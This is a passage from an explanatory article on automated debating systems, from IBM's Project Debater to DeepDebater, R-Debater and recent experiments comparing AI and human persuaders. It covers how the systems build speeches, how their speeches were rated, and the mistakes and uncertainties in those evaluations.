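| 3–4. Prepared opening and general arguments | Industries exploit desperate people, and Germany's constitution protects human dignity |
| 5. Introduction to the themes | Casinos bring crime, and there are "other issues" |
| 6. Three paragraphs of mined arguments | Crime, then gambling and the lottery, then corruption and morals |
| 7. Summary | The main claim of each paragraph again |
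| 8–9. Pre-closing and a reply to something the opponent may say | The opponent will try to "whitewash" the exploitation of weak people |
| 10. Closing | Thanks for listening |

The system introduced only one theme, crime, by name. It opened the second paragraph with "Let's explore another idea", probably because it had found no good theme for that group.

The team also wrote jokes for common themes to give the system some personality. Before its arguments about crime, it remarked that a criminal couldn't do much to "an innocent piece of software like me". It made exactly the same joke in a speech in favour of banning tattoos. Each audience would normally hear the joke once, but anyone who reads several speeches will notice the repetition. The tattoo speech and one on the blockade of the Gaza Strip also share, almost word for word, a general argument that people should abandon whatever does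 more harm than good and can't be fixed.

### What the speeches contained

Slonim and colleagues' word counts for the 78 motions separate the replies to the opponent from the restated claims that introduced them.

| Kind of text | Share of words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mined arguments | 41.8% | Newspapers |
| Knowledge base | 27.0% | Texts that people wrote or edited in advance |
| Stock phrases | 17.6% | Greetings, transitions and other standard wording |
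| Rebuttal | 11.3% | Newspapers, the knowledge base or iDebate |
| Rebuttal leads | 2.4% | The opponent's claims, as the system restated them |

The shares add up to 100.1% because of rounding. Newspapers therefore supplied at least 41.8% of the words, and at most 55.5% if all the rebuttal also came from them. People wrote or edited most of the rest specifically for the system. These figures cover all three speeches. The opening speech came before the opponent had spoken, so replies must have made up a larger share of the other two.

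When the search found little, newspaper sentences made up less of the speech. The opening speech on the Gaza blockade has only about 260 words, and four of its 17 sentences seem to come from newspapers. Two of those four report the same organisation's conclusion that the blockade is illegal, so the check for repetition didn't always work.

### Choosing which words to stress

Synthesised speech that gives every word the same weight is tiring to listen to and can obscure the point. In "Preschool helps poor children", stressing "poor" answers someone who thinks only rich families benefit, while stressing "helps" answers someone who thinks preschool does nothing. Human speakers choose which word to stress without much thought, but Project Debater had to predict it from the text.

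Mass, Shechtman and colleagues (2018), in *Word Emphasis Prediction for Expressive Text to Speech*, trained a deep neural network to predict which words to stress, using speeches people had given to audiences. It had higher precision and recall than machine-learning methods that relied on hand-designed features. In a listening test, people found the synthetic speech more expressive when the predicted words were stressed. The test did not measure whether the stress made an argument more convincing.

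The synthesiser also had to make a stressed word sound stressed, usually by varying its pitch more and drawing out its sounds. In a second 2018 paper, Slava Shechtman and Moran Mordechay, also at IBM, predicted the *prosody* (melody and rhythm) of emphatic speech using a *long short-term memory* network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Slonim and colleagues cite both papers as the basis for the voice, which they say the team developed to suit argumentative content. Amer described the voice as soft and human-like "with a metallic edge".

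Later synthesisers handle emphasis inside a single neural network. The one in *Supervised and Unsupervised Approaches for Controlling Narrow Lexical Focus* (2021) receives the sounds of the sentence along with a yes-or-no mark for emphasis, and learns from recordings how emphasis should sound. People or programs must first mark the emphasis in the recordings. *Explicit Emphasis Control in Text-to-Speech Synthesis* describes programs that do this by giving every word an emphasis score.

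None of these methods takes account of how the opponent spoke, although people in a heated exchange often react to each other's tone. *Debatts* (2024) presents a speech synthesiser for rebuttals that takes the debating style from the opponent's speech and the voice's identity from a recording of the speaker.

### Summary or advocacy?

The mined part of a Project Debater speech is an *extractive summary*, made by selecting existing sentences instead of writing new ones. Someone who wanted a quick overview of the published arguments for banning tattoos, for example, could learn quite a lot from such a summary.

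But the speech summarises only one side, and nearly half of it isn't extracted from newspapers. Every step in building it also removes something that a fair account might need.

| Step | What can drop out |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Everything for the other side, and many balanced sentences whose side is unclear |
| Removing repetitions | How many sources made the point, and any qualification in the discarded versions |
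| Choosing groups | Subjects with few arguments or weak ones, even if they matter a great deal to some people |
| Choosing arguments | Duller findings, such as a study that found only a small effect |
| Introducing the theme | The limits of each finding, because one general claim now covers them all |
| Rephrasing | Occasionally, words that the meaning depends on |
| Filling the template | Any doubts, since the opponent's view appears only as something to answer |

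Most of these losses suit an advocate. For instance, removing repetitions makes a speech more interesting, but the audience can't tell whether a point came from one newspaper or fifty. Key point analysis does count how often each point is made.

Losing context can also change a sentence's meaning. In the surrogacy speech in *Debatable Intelligence*, Project Debater argues for a ban and says surrogacy "creates greater health risks for women and children were factually untrue". The original sentence almost certainly reported that claims about greater health risks were untrue. The system seems to have dropped the beginning of the sentence and used a denial as an argument. Even so, 12 of the 15 people who rated the speech agreed that it was a good opening.

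The speech in favour of making organ donation mandatory is a milder example. It cites polls in which about 90% of Americans support organ donation, along with similar results from Scotland and South Africa. A person can admire donation and still object strongly to compulsion, so the polls are weak evidence for the motion, yet they make up most of the evidence in the speech. Even if all the figures are accurate, a listener could easily conclude that most people support mandatory donation.

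Other mistakes hurt the speaker's case. The tattoo speech includes research suggesting that frequent tattooing could improve the body's immune responses, which is a reason not to ban tattoos. The casino speech reports that a new casino in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would take business from existing casinos, which is little reason to ban them all. IBM's team had a strong reason to fix errors like these, because they made the system a worse debater, but much less reason to fix the organ donation error, which helps the speaker's case unless the opponent notices it.

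### DeepDebater

Large language models can write a speech without a template, so more recent systems concentrate on giving them reliable material. DeepDebater, the policy debate system that Roush and colleagues presented in November 2025, searches a collection of more than three million *cards*. A card is a quotation, often several pages long, from a published source, with the important passages highlighted, a full citation, and a *tag*, a short statement of what the quotation is supposed to prove. American school and college debaters prepared all the cards for real tournaments.

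DeepDebater builds each part of its case with a team of agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. One agent proposes an argument, another searches for cards, and a reviewer criticises the draft. They repeat this until the reviewer approves the draft or they reach a fixed limit. Separate teams find evidence that a problem exists, that nobody is solving it and that the proposed plan would solve it. For the opposing side, other teams argue that the plan would cause new harms or that a different plan would be better. Every later speech takes the whole debate so far as input. An OpenAI speech model reads the speeches aloud, and another program animates a portrait to match. A full round cost $1 to $3 without sound or animation, because the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model by 2025 standards.

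In the first of two evaluations by Roush and colleagues, five experienced debate coaches compared three of the system's arguments with three that people had written on the same topic, without knowing which were which. They repeated the comparison three times. On a scale of 1 to 5, the system's arguments averaged 4.32 for quality and the human ones 3.65. For how faithfully the tags summarised the cards, the averages were 4.81 and 4.05.

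The team then simulated 20 debates against opening cases that people had written. A judge based on Google's Gemini gave DeepDebater 17 wins, or 85%, but with so few debates, its true win rate against these cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Claude gave it 80% and GPT-4.1 gave it 83%, although 20 single decisions can't produce 83%. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may favour writing in their own style. They also don't describe anyone defending the human cases in the later speeches, so the result is weak evidence of how DeepDebater would do against a good debater who could answer back.

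DeepDebater keeps more of each source than Project Debater did. It includes the original passage and its citation, so a reader can check whether they support the argument. But it also writes a new introduction to each card, which can go beyond the evidence. Its sample debate about creating a North American Union, similar to the European Union, quotes an article by Marina Caparini, formerly of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, on the worldwide harm from organised crime. Caparini concludes that fighting such crime requires international cooperation. In DeepDebater's introduction, her article "directly proves the necessity" of a union with institutions above the national governments. The introduction also applies her comparison between deaths from crime and deaths from war to "the hemisphere".

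The quotation is genuine, but Roush and colleagues warn that the system can produce claims that are "factually referenced but misleading", and say they didn't design it to put truthfulness first. The selection of cards is also partisan, since debaters chose and highlighted each one to win an argument.

### R-Debater

In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that draws on past debates instead of published sources. They took 1,000 debates from Chinese tournaments, split them into individual speeches and had a language model label the kinds of reasoning in each, such as arguing from an example, an expert's opinion or a bad consequence. The model also graded how well the speaker used each kind.

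To write its next speech, R-Debater first looks for gaps and contradictions in what the opponent has said. It then finds relevant speeches in the collection and writes a draft. Another agent checks that the draft keeps to its side, addresses the debate and uses suitable reasoning, and sends it back for revision if it doesn't. This agent doesn't check whether the facts are right or whether the draft matches the retrieved speeches.

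The team tested R-Debater on 32 other debates and scored the results automatically. The table shows the scores for factual accuracy and use of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two of the three language models the team tried.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Retrieved text added to the request | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Agent4Debate, an earlier system of several agents | 0.63 | 0.62 |
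| R-Debater | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Most of the improvement came from having any retrieved text at all. R-Debater's more elaborate process added little with GPT-4o and more with Claude.

Twenty university debaters also chose the speech they preferred from the four methods. They picked R-Debater 76% of the time and the language model alone 8% of the time, and never picked the method that simply added retrieved text. The exact percentages would fit as few as 38 choices, so the differences between the less popular methods may not mean much. Still, the debaters did not prefer simple retrieval to the language model alone, even though simple retrieval's factual scores were more than twice as high.

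Of the three systems, R-Debater has the weakest connection to sources. A past speech can show how somebody argued and which examples they used, but the speaker may have misremembered or exaggerated the facts, and R-Debater can exaggerate them further. In a debate about young employees who challenge workplace culture, it retrieved an example about one technology company, Meituan, where employee feedback had reportedly led to innovation. It then wrote that "many successful companies" have benefited from such feedback, without naming Meituan, so a listener couldn't check even the one example behind the claim.

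## Rating the speeches: crowd scores and later comparisons

*Rated quality* is how good people think a speech is, usually given as a score on a scale such as 1 to 5. *Opinion change* is the difference between people's views of the motion before and after a speech. A debating coach who opposes subsidised preschool could rate a speech in favour of it 5 out of 5 and still vote against the subsidy. An undecided listener might switch sides because of one surprising figure in a speech they found clumsy.

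Project Debater's live audiences voted on the motion and also said which side had done more to enrich their knowledge. Slonim told Amer that the system scored significantly higher than its human opponents on the knowledge question in almost all its debates, though it lost the 2019 vote.

IBM's team used ratings for its main evaluation because votes at live debates were hard to repeat and compare. Slonim pointed out that the side with more supporters at the start has a harder job, and that assembling a large, impartial audience is difficult even once. With ratings, the team could test dozens of motions and evaluate other programs' speeches in the same way.

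### Nine opening speeches on each motion

Slonim and colleagues knew of no other autonomous debating system to compare with Project Debater over a whole debate, so they compared opening speeches, which simpler programs could also produce. For each of the 78 test motions, they collected nine speeches: one from Project Debater, one from each of six simpler methods and two from expert human debaters. Slonim described the methods in the 2021 tutorial.

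| Method | Where the speech came from |
|---|---|
| Summit | A program that summarises several documents together |
| Speech-GPT2 | GPT-2, trained further on about 2,000 human debate speeches |
| Arg-GPT2 | Arguments from GPT-2, trained further on about 5,000 good human arguments |
| Arg-Search | Arguments found by ArgumenText, another argument search tool |
| Arg-Human1 | Arguments that people had written |
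| Arg-Human2 | Arguments that Project Debater had found and people had then selected |

GPT-2 is an early large language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It could write a whole speech by itself, so Speech-GPT2 worked more like a modern system than the other systems tested.

Fifteen experienced crowd workers read each speech without knowing who or what had produced it. They rated their agreement with the statement "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic" from 1 to 5. The team also included control speeches to identify unreliable raters, according to *Debatable Intelligence*. Nine speeches on each of 78 motions make 702 speeches, or more than 10,000 ratings at 15 per speech.

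Project Debater averaged 4.1, and Speech-GPT2 averaged 3.2. Only the expert debaters beat Project Debater, as Nature Asia reported in its summary of the paper. Slonim told Amer that the system was "somewhat inferior on average" to the experts.

The raters seem to have been generous, since Speech-GPT2 averaged above the middle of the scale even though GPT-2 often became incoherent over long texts. A score of 4.1 is therefore more useful for comparison with the other methods than as an absolute rating out of five.

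Project Debater scored higher than the two methods based on human arguments. People had written or selected every argument in those methods' speeches, so the arguments should have been at least as good as those Project Debater found by itself. Its higher score suggests that raters cared about how a speech was organised as well as the arguments in it, which would support the team's decision to put so much work into themes, transitions and rephrasing. But Project Debater also drew on its prepared texts, so human writing probably accounts for some of its advantage.

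The raters judged whether a speech was good "for supporting the topic", so a speech that gave the objections as much room as the arguments in favour would have deserved a low score. They also didn't have to check any facts, and most of them approved of the surrogacy speech in which the system had turned a denial into an argument. The scores measure how well a speech works as advocacy, and a high score doesn't show that the speech described the subject accurately.

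### A longer test

An opening speech does not reply to an opponent, so the team ran a second test on the 78 motions. For each motion, twenty people read Project Debater's opening speech, an opposing speech and Project Debater's second speech, which included its rebuttal. This time they rated the statement "The first speaker is exemplifying a decent performance in this debate."

The average score was above 3 on 75 of the 78 motions (96%) and at least 4 on 50 of them (64%), so raters usually agreed that Project Debater had performed decently.

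"Decent" is a modest standard, however, because a rater could think the first speaker performed decently and still clearly lost. GPT-2's speeches averaged 3.2 in the other test, so an average just above 3 is also weak evidence of success, although the two tests used different statements and their scores aren't directly comparable.

Slonim acknowledged three limits of the test. It left out the closing speech, it compared Project Debater with simple controls rather than a human expert in the same role, and its raters read the debate instead of hearing it, as a live audience would.

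Reading the speeches instead of hearing them could have raised or lowered the scores. A reader can go back over a paragraph and notice that it has nothing to do with the motion, which a listener is more likely to miss. But a reader doesn't hear the synthetic voice or watch a human opponent win over the audience.

Raters also gave a single score to the first speaker's whole performance. A strong opening could make up for a weak reply, so the results are weak evidence about rebuttal, which Slonim considered the hardest part of the system's job. A test in which raters read the same opening speech followed by different replies would have measured rebuttal better.

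### What went wrong

Slonim and colleagues examined 36 motions, separate from these 78, for mistakes, and divided the 36 into three groups by rating. The table gives the average length of Project Debater's three speeches in each group, and how long they would last at 150 words a minute, a normal speaking pace.

| Rating | Average words | Approximate speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,496 | 10 minutes |
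| Medium | 1,155 | 7 minutes 40 seconds |
| Low | 793 | 5 minutes 20 seconds |

At that pace, the system would have filled its ten minutes in the high group but only about half that time in the low group. The shortage was mainly of newspaper material, so the short speeches also tended to have less evidence. When it ran out of evidence, Project Debater couldn't explain a point more fully or think of an example, as a human debater can.

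Length may also have influenced the raters directly. Gleize and colleagues kept their pairs of arguments to similar lengths because people tend to prefer the longer one. A short speech could therefore have lost marks both for having fewer arguments and for being short, and the word counts can't separate these effects.

Some speeches had enough material, but it was the wrong kind. The most damaging mistake was to use a sentence that supported the other side. Sarcasm was one possible cause. Slonim gave the example of a text reporting that university "scientists" blamed global warming for an increase in violence. The quotation marks around "scientists" show that the writer is mocking the claim, but the sentence otherwise looks like evidence from a study. A program that misses the sarcasm will present the sentence as research on the harm global warming does.

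Other passages went off topic. In one of Slonim's examples, the system drifted from physical education to sex education and back. In a debate on artificial insemination, it used arguments about livestock. Newspapers write about farmers breeding animals this way, and a sentence on the benefits for a dairy herd can mention the right concept, cite a study and take a clear side. It could therefore pass every check that the earlier sections described. To reject it, the system would have needed information that the debate was about people.

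The newspapers also contained mistakes. According to one sentence in Slonim's list, global warming would bring the "malaria virus" to hilly areas, but a parasite causes malaria. The sentence is on topic and supports the right side, so a rater who doesn't know what causes malaria would probably see nothing wrong with it.

Some of these errors would affect a rating more than others. Almost anybody would notice a mention of cattle in a debate about fertility treatment. A wrong stance is also fairly easy to spot, at least when reading a transcript. Factual errors and misleading selections of evidence are much harder to notice, so a team that used the ratings to improve its system would tend to fix the obvious mistakes first.

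### Reed's verdict and the "comfort zone"

*Nature* invited Chris Reed to write a commentary on the paper for the same issue, according to his research centre, ARG-tech. Reed had followed the system since its public debut, when he was the only academic in a room of about 50 journalists. Writing in The Conversation in 2018, he found the first speech coherent and persuasive, and was impressed by the grammar of sentences that the system might have assembled from several articles. But he felt the structure broke down as the speech went on, moving back and forth between topics. The later rebuttal sounded to him "increasingly like mere repetition".

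Reed attributed this to the system having "only the most rudimentary notion of argument structure". He also complained that it couldn't adapt its language to its audience. He thought software like this would be most useful as a member of a human team, where it could add information or criticise people's reasoning before they made a decision. He said "we are most certainly not on the verge" of AI out-debating people, and compared the technology of 2018 to the Romans' experiments with steam power, many centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

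By 2021 he was more impressed with how the system dealt with an opponent. In Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, he praised it for "responding on the fly to human discourse" and for using knowledge from very large collections of text. He still thought its missteps showed how "definingly human" argument is.

Slonim and colleagues had a related explanation for why debate was so hard. They argued that the games in which computers had beaten people lay within AI's "comfort zone" and that debate lay outside it. Slonim, in *Project Debater*, listed four features of games such as chess and Go that make them suitable for computers:

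- It is easy to tell who won, so a program can learn by trial and error.
- The moves are well defined, and a program can calculate how good each one is.
- There are huge numbers of recorded games to learn from.
- A program can win with tactics that people don't understand.

Debate has no clear winners and no list of legal moves, and recorded debates are scarce. A speaker whose reasoning the audience can't follow will probably lose, however brilliant that reasoning is.

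The argument is that debate is a different kind of problem from a board game, and that computers would therefore remain worse at it than people, at least for some time. Nature Asia included that qualification, reporting the paper's conclusion as true "for now".

### Language models as judges and speakers

The 2021 speeches later served as a test for newer models. *Debatable Intelligence*, which Slonim co-wrote, reuses 631 of them, on 76 of the original motions. The researchers first tested whether language models could replace human raters. They gave 23 models the crowd workers' instructions and asked them to score the speeches on the same scale.

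A model can agree with people about which speeches are better and still give different marks. To measure agreement on the order, the researchers used a version of *Kendall's tau*. In its simplest form, with no ties, it is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a person and a model each rank five speeches, which gives ten pairs. If they agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two, tau is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. Tau would be the same if the model scored every speech one point lower than the person did.

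The larger models generally ranked the speeches more like people did, although OpenAI's o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest. The strong models also gave lower scores than people did, especially to speeches written by software. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, much as people had, but it gave Speech-GPT2 about 1.5, almost two points less than the human raters did.

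Some of this harshness may be justified. The 2021 raters scored GPT-2 generously, and a stricter judge might be right to mark down a fluent speech with little substance. But each human score averaged 15 people's ratings, which smooths out extreme opinions, while each model's score came from that model alone.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 152 new opening speeches, two for each motion, to match the number from human experts. They asked for about 600 words to keep the speeches similar in length to the old ones. Five models then judged them: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 mini. All five rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of the human experts.

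People did not rate the new speeches, so it isn't certain that a crowd like the one in 2021 would have agreed. Earlier research had found that model judges can rate their own writing too highly and give too much weight to style and grammar. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking, with loose sentences that listeners forgive, while GPT-4.1's speeches were polished text. A judge that gave too much weight to tidy prose would score GPT-4.1's speeches higher even if their arguments were no better.

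Favouritism between related models can't explain the whole result, because three of the five judges came from companies other than OpenAI. A shared tendency to rate polished writing higher might explain it. The researchers could test this by having GPT-4.1 tidy up the human transcripts without changing the arguments, then having people and models rate both versions.

### A hundred debates against people

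In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from Meta, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters and had people judge the results. The debates followed the Oxford style, in which one side supports a motion and the other opposes it. Each had six turns, so the model had to keep responding to what its opponent said.

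Five people judged each debate without knowing who the speakers were. They chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality. This design avoids two weaknesses of IBM's longer test, because the model faced experts directly and the judges said who had won instead of whether one side had performed decently.

The model's win rate was 51.2%. With five judgements of each of 100 debates, that would be 256 wins out of 500. If all 500 were independent, the model's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 56%. The real uncertainty is greater, because five people judging the same debate are reacting to the same arguments. The result is consistent with the model being slightly better or slightly worse than these debaters, but not far behind them.

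It also ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score, ahead of 15 of the 20 humans. But the humans averaged only five debates each, so one bad performance could have moved someone several places down the list. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that it did better than its even win rate suggests.

The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. They scored about the same on most aspects of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. These results partly support the suspicion that language models benefit from polished writing, but a model whose only strength was polish should have scored lower than the humans on substance.

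Belluzzo and colleagues also measured the judges' opinions before and after each debate. The judges tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether that side was the model or a human. It is hard to say whether they were persuaded by the side that argued better, or called a side the winner because its position had started to seem right.

### How the argument has held up

These results contradict the prediction that people would stay ahead. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a little over three years after the *Nature* paper and six years after Reed compared the technology to Roman steam power. By the end of 2026 it was well behind the best models. Both forecasts fairly described the systems of their day, but the gap closed much faster than Reed's comparison implied.

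IBM's account of how debate differs from chess has held up better, though some of the differences mattered less than the team thought. The clearest example is the shortage of recorded debates. Language models learned to argue for a position without millions of formal debates, because they train on enormous amounts of ordinary text that includes arguments in essays, court judgments and online quarrels.

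The lack of a clear winner is still a problem, and is why Belluzzo and colleagues needed five judges for every debate. It hasn't prevented progress, because developers can train models on people's preferences between two answers even when people often disagree. But a program trained this way learns to produce what people prefer, so a misleading argument counts as a good one if the judges like it. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules determine checkmate, whatever spectators think.

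The outcome of a debate also depends on the audience. Roush and colleagues observe that Project Debater spoke to fairly general audiences, while specialists judge policy debate. A system could do well with one audience and badly with the other, since a general listener may reward a clear summary that an expert finds superficial.

The last of the four differences remains, which is that a debater has to win with arguments the audience can follow, whereas a chess program can beat a grandmaster with a move nobody in the room understands. Listeners therefore have some chance to examine what they hear, and this safeguard works better when an opponent can point out what the speech left out.

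## Persuasion: changing what an audience thinks

Persuasion is moving an audience's opinion towards a position that somebody chose beforehand. Informing has no such target. A researcher who tells parents what studies of preschool found has succeeded if the parents know more afterwards, even if they disagree about subsidies. A campaigner for subsidies who gives the same talk has failed if the parents learn a lot but then oppose subsidies.

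Manipulation also has a target, but it works by getting around people's judgement, for example by lying to them or hiding who is behind a message. A speaker who quotes only the ten studies that suit the case tells no lies, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that is manipulation or ordinary advocacy.

Who wins a debate depends on the rules for judging it. Under IBM's rule, the side that gained more supporters between two audience votes won, so a dull speaker could beat one who put people off. A panel of expert judges might have awarded the same debate to the side that answered more of its opponent's arguments.

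### The 2018 debates

Project Debater's first two public debates took place in a packed conference room at IBM's San Francisco office. According to The Irish Times, many IBM employees were in the audience and may have wanted the machine to win. The audience voted on the motions and also compared the speakers on delivery and on how much each had taught them.

In the space debate, Project Debater argued that exploration advances science and inspires young people. Noa Ovadia replied that governments had better uses for the money, including research on Earth. The system answered that the technological and economic benefits outweighed other spending, then repeated the economic point several times in slightly different words. It also said "voiceover" mid-sentence because it had taken the passage from a video transcript.

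Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition* reports that Ovadia gained two people overall from an audience of a few dozen. In the telemedicine debate, Project Debater won nine people over from Dan Zafrir. Scientific American later counted the two debates as one win and one near tie.

The audience thought the human speakers had better delivery in both debates but that Project Debater did more to enrich their knowledge, according to Newcomb (2018) in *Resolved*. In the space debate, a majority thought Project Debater enriched their knowledge more, even though the vote moved slightly towards Ovadia (IBM Research, *AI learns the art of debate*).

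These votes are weak evidence of how persuasive the system was. In a room of 40 people, two loyal employees would be 5% of the audience, enough to have cancelled out Ovadia's lead or added to Project Debater's. The human speakers also had an advantage, since they had encountered the system several times beforehand.

### The 2019 debate

Harish Natarajan first debated Project Debater on stage in February 2019, on whether to subsidise preschool. About 700 people attended, according to GovTech, and 416 of them voted both before and after. CNN (2019) reported the results. The last row of the table is the remainder after the other two.

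| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour (Project Debater's side) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against (Natarajan's side) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Neither | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan therefore gained about 71 voters overall. VentureBeat (2019) called the vote a draw, on the grounds that 17% of the audience had changed their minds on each side. That seems to count one shift twice, because the 17 points Project Debater lost are the same 17 points Natarajan gained.

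CNN's reporter thought Natarajan challenged specific parts of Project Debater's case, such as its assumption that a government could afford every helpful programme. The system's rebuttal sounded more like a continuation of its opening speech, and it saved its best counterarguments for the closing statement.

Project Debater won easily on the separate question about knowledge. VentureBeat reported more than 50% for the system and about 20% for Natarajan, while Synced reported almost 60% and 20%. GovTech reported that Natarajan was ahead, but that is probably a mistake, because the other reports agree with each other.

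The totals don't establish that people learned from the machine and then sided with Natarajan, because nearly all of those who moved to his side could have been among the 20% who said they had learned more from him.

### The ceiling effect

A *ceiling effect* occurs when a score starts too close to its maximum to rise much. Slonim and colleagues pointed out that Project Debater had this problem in 2019. It started with 79% of the audience on its side, so it could win over at most the remaining 21%, while Natarajan, who started with 13%, could win over as much as 87%.

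A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose both speakers are equally persuasive, and each wins over a quarter of the people not already on their side. Project Debater gains a quarter of 21%, or 5.25 points. Natarajan gains a quarter of 87%, or 21.75 points, and 19.75 of those come from Project Debater's supporters. Support for the subsidy then falls to 79 + 5.25 − 19.75, or 64.5%. The table compares this with a second case, in which Natarajan wins over a fifth of those not already on his side and Project Debater wins over nobody.

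| | In favour | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Both win over a quarter | 64.5% | 31.5% | 4% |
| Only Natarajan wins anyone over, a fifth | 63.2% | 30.4% | 6.4% |

Both cases come close to the real result, although they describe very different debates. In the first, the system was as persuasive as one of the world's best debaters and lost heavily because of the audience's initial opinions. In the second, it persuaded no one. The second case fits slightly better, but the model is too crude for that to mean much. For example, it assumes that a firm supporter of subsidies is as easy to persuade as someone with no opinion. A count of how many people switched in each direction would be much more informative than the totals.

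Even that count would not isolate the debate's effect, because nobody asked a similar audience to vote twice without hearing a debate. Some people might have changed their answer simply because they had spent an hour thinking about preschool.

### Measuring persuasion with a control group

Recent experiments deal with both problems by randomly assigning people to persuaders and including a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with skilled humans, covering four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

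In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. This group is an *active control* because its members also have a conversation and answer the same questions twice. If both groups start at the same level, and the persuader's group finishes at 60 and the control group at 52, the persuader's effect is 8 points.

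The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's additional effect |
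|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI also did better with people who started out opposed. Of these, 48% supported the proposal after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

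The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

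The AI normally replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its advantage in these chats therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write, and there is little sign that its arguments were better or more cleverly put.

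### Dense information and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to suspect that the quantity of information mattered. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, they had found that giving people a lot of information was the most effective strategy for an AI persuader, and that conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more. The AI models in the 2026 policy experiments all had instructions to use this strategy.

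The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This suggests that a false claim can persuade about as well as a true one, though 13 groups is a small sample and the groups differed in other ways too.

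Participants were poor at detecting false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of false claims they had read (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. This is a reason for caution about Project Debater's good results on the knowledge question, which measured what people felt they had learned rather than what they knew.

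Slonim told Amer in 2021 that confronting people with evidence in an ordinary conversation, as opposed to a debate, would probably make them defensive. Among these participants, giving a lot of information worked well, even with opponents. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about policy, and Slonim may still be right about people who feel someone is attacking a belief they care about.

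### How long the effects last

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, most of the effect had worn off. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research, but it could matter a good deal because people may talk to AI many times.

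### Why a chat is not a speech

These numbers don't show how much better a modern system would have done against Natarajan. In a chat, people can say what bothers them about a proposal and get an answer to that point. Project Debater gave one speech to hundreds of people with different doubts. It also faced an opponent who could point out the weaknesses in its case, whereas the AI in the experiments talked with each participant one-on-one, without an opponent.

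The amount of material also differs. A typical participant received roughly six 294-word replies from the AI, nearly 1,800 words in total, which is more than Project Debater's three speeches contained even on its best-rated motions. Participants could also reread or skim the replies. In a timed spoken debate, both sides have equal time and talk at about the same speed, so an advantage based on quantity would probably shrink.

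The units don't match either. An effect of 8 points in the chat experiments means that average agreement rose by 8 on a 100-point scale. A gain of 17 points in 2019 means that the share of voters on Natarajan's side rose by 17 percentage points. Someone's vote might switch if their agreement fell from 52 to 48, but probably wouldn't if it fell from 95 to 60.

Hackenburg and colleagues say people might be more persuasive in speech or face to face, where rapport matters more. They also cite research that found only a small benefit from using video instead of text in political messages, so the difference may not be large.

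### The vaccination chatbot

IBM's team also used its debating technology for public health. In December 2020 it began working with Johns Hopkins University on VIRA (Vaccine Information Resource Assistant), a chatbot for people who were unsure about COVID-19 vaccines. VIRA opened to the public in July 2021 on a website and WhatsApp.

VIRA worked much like Project Debater's rebuttal. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes how a neural network compared each message with a list of expected concerns, such as whether the vaccine affects pregnancy. The list eventually had 181 concerns. Medical and public health experts had written several answers of up to 280 characters for each concern, and the program picked one at random. If no concern matched well enough, it gave a standard reply. Because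 the program used only prewritten answers, it couldn't invent a medical fact.

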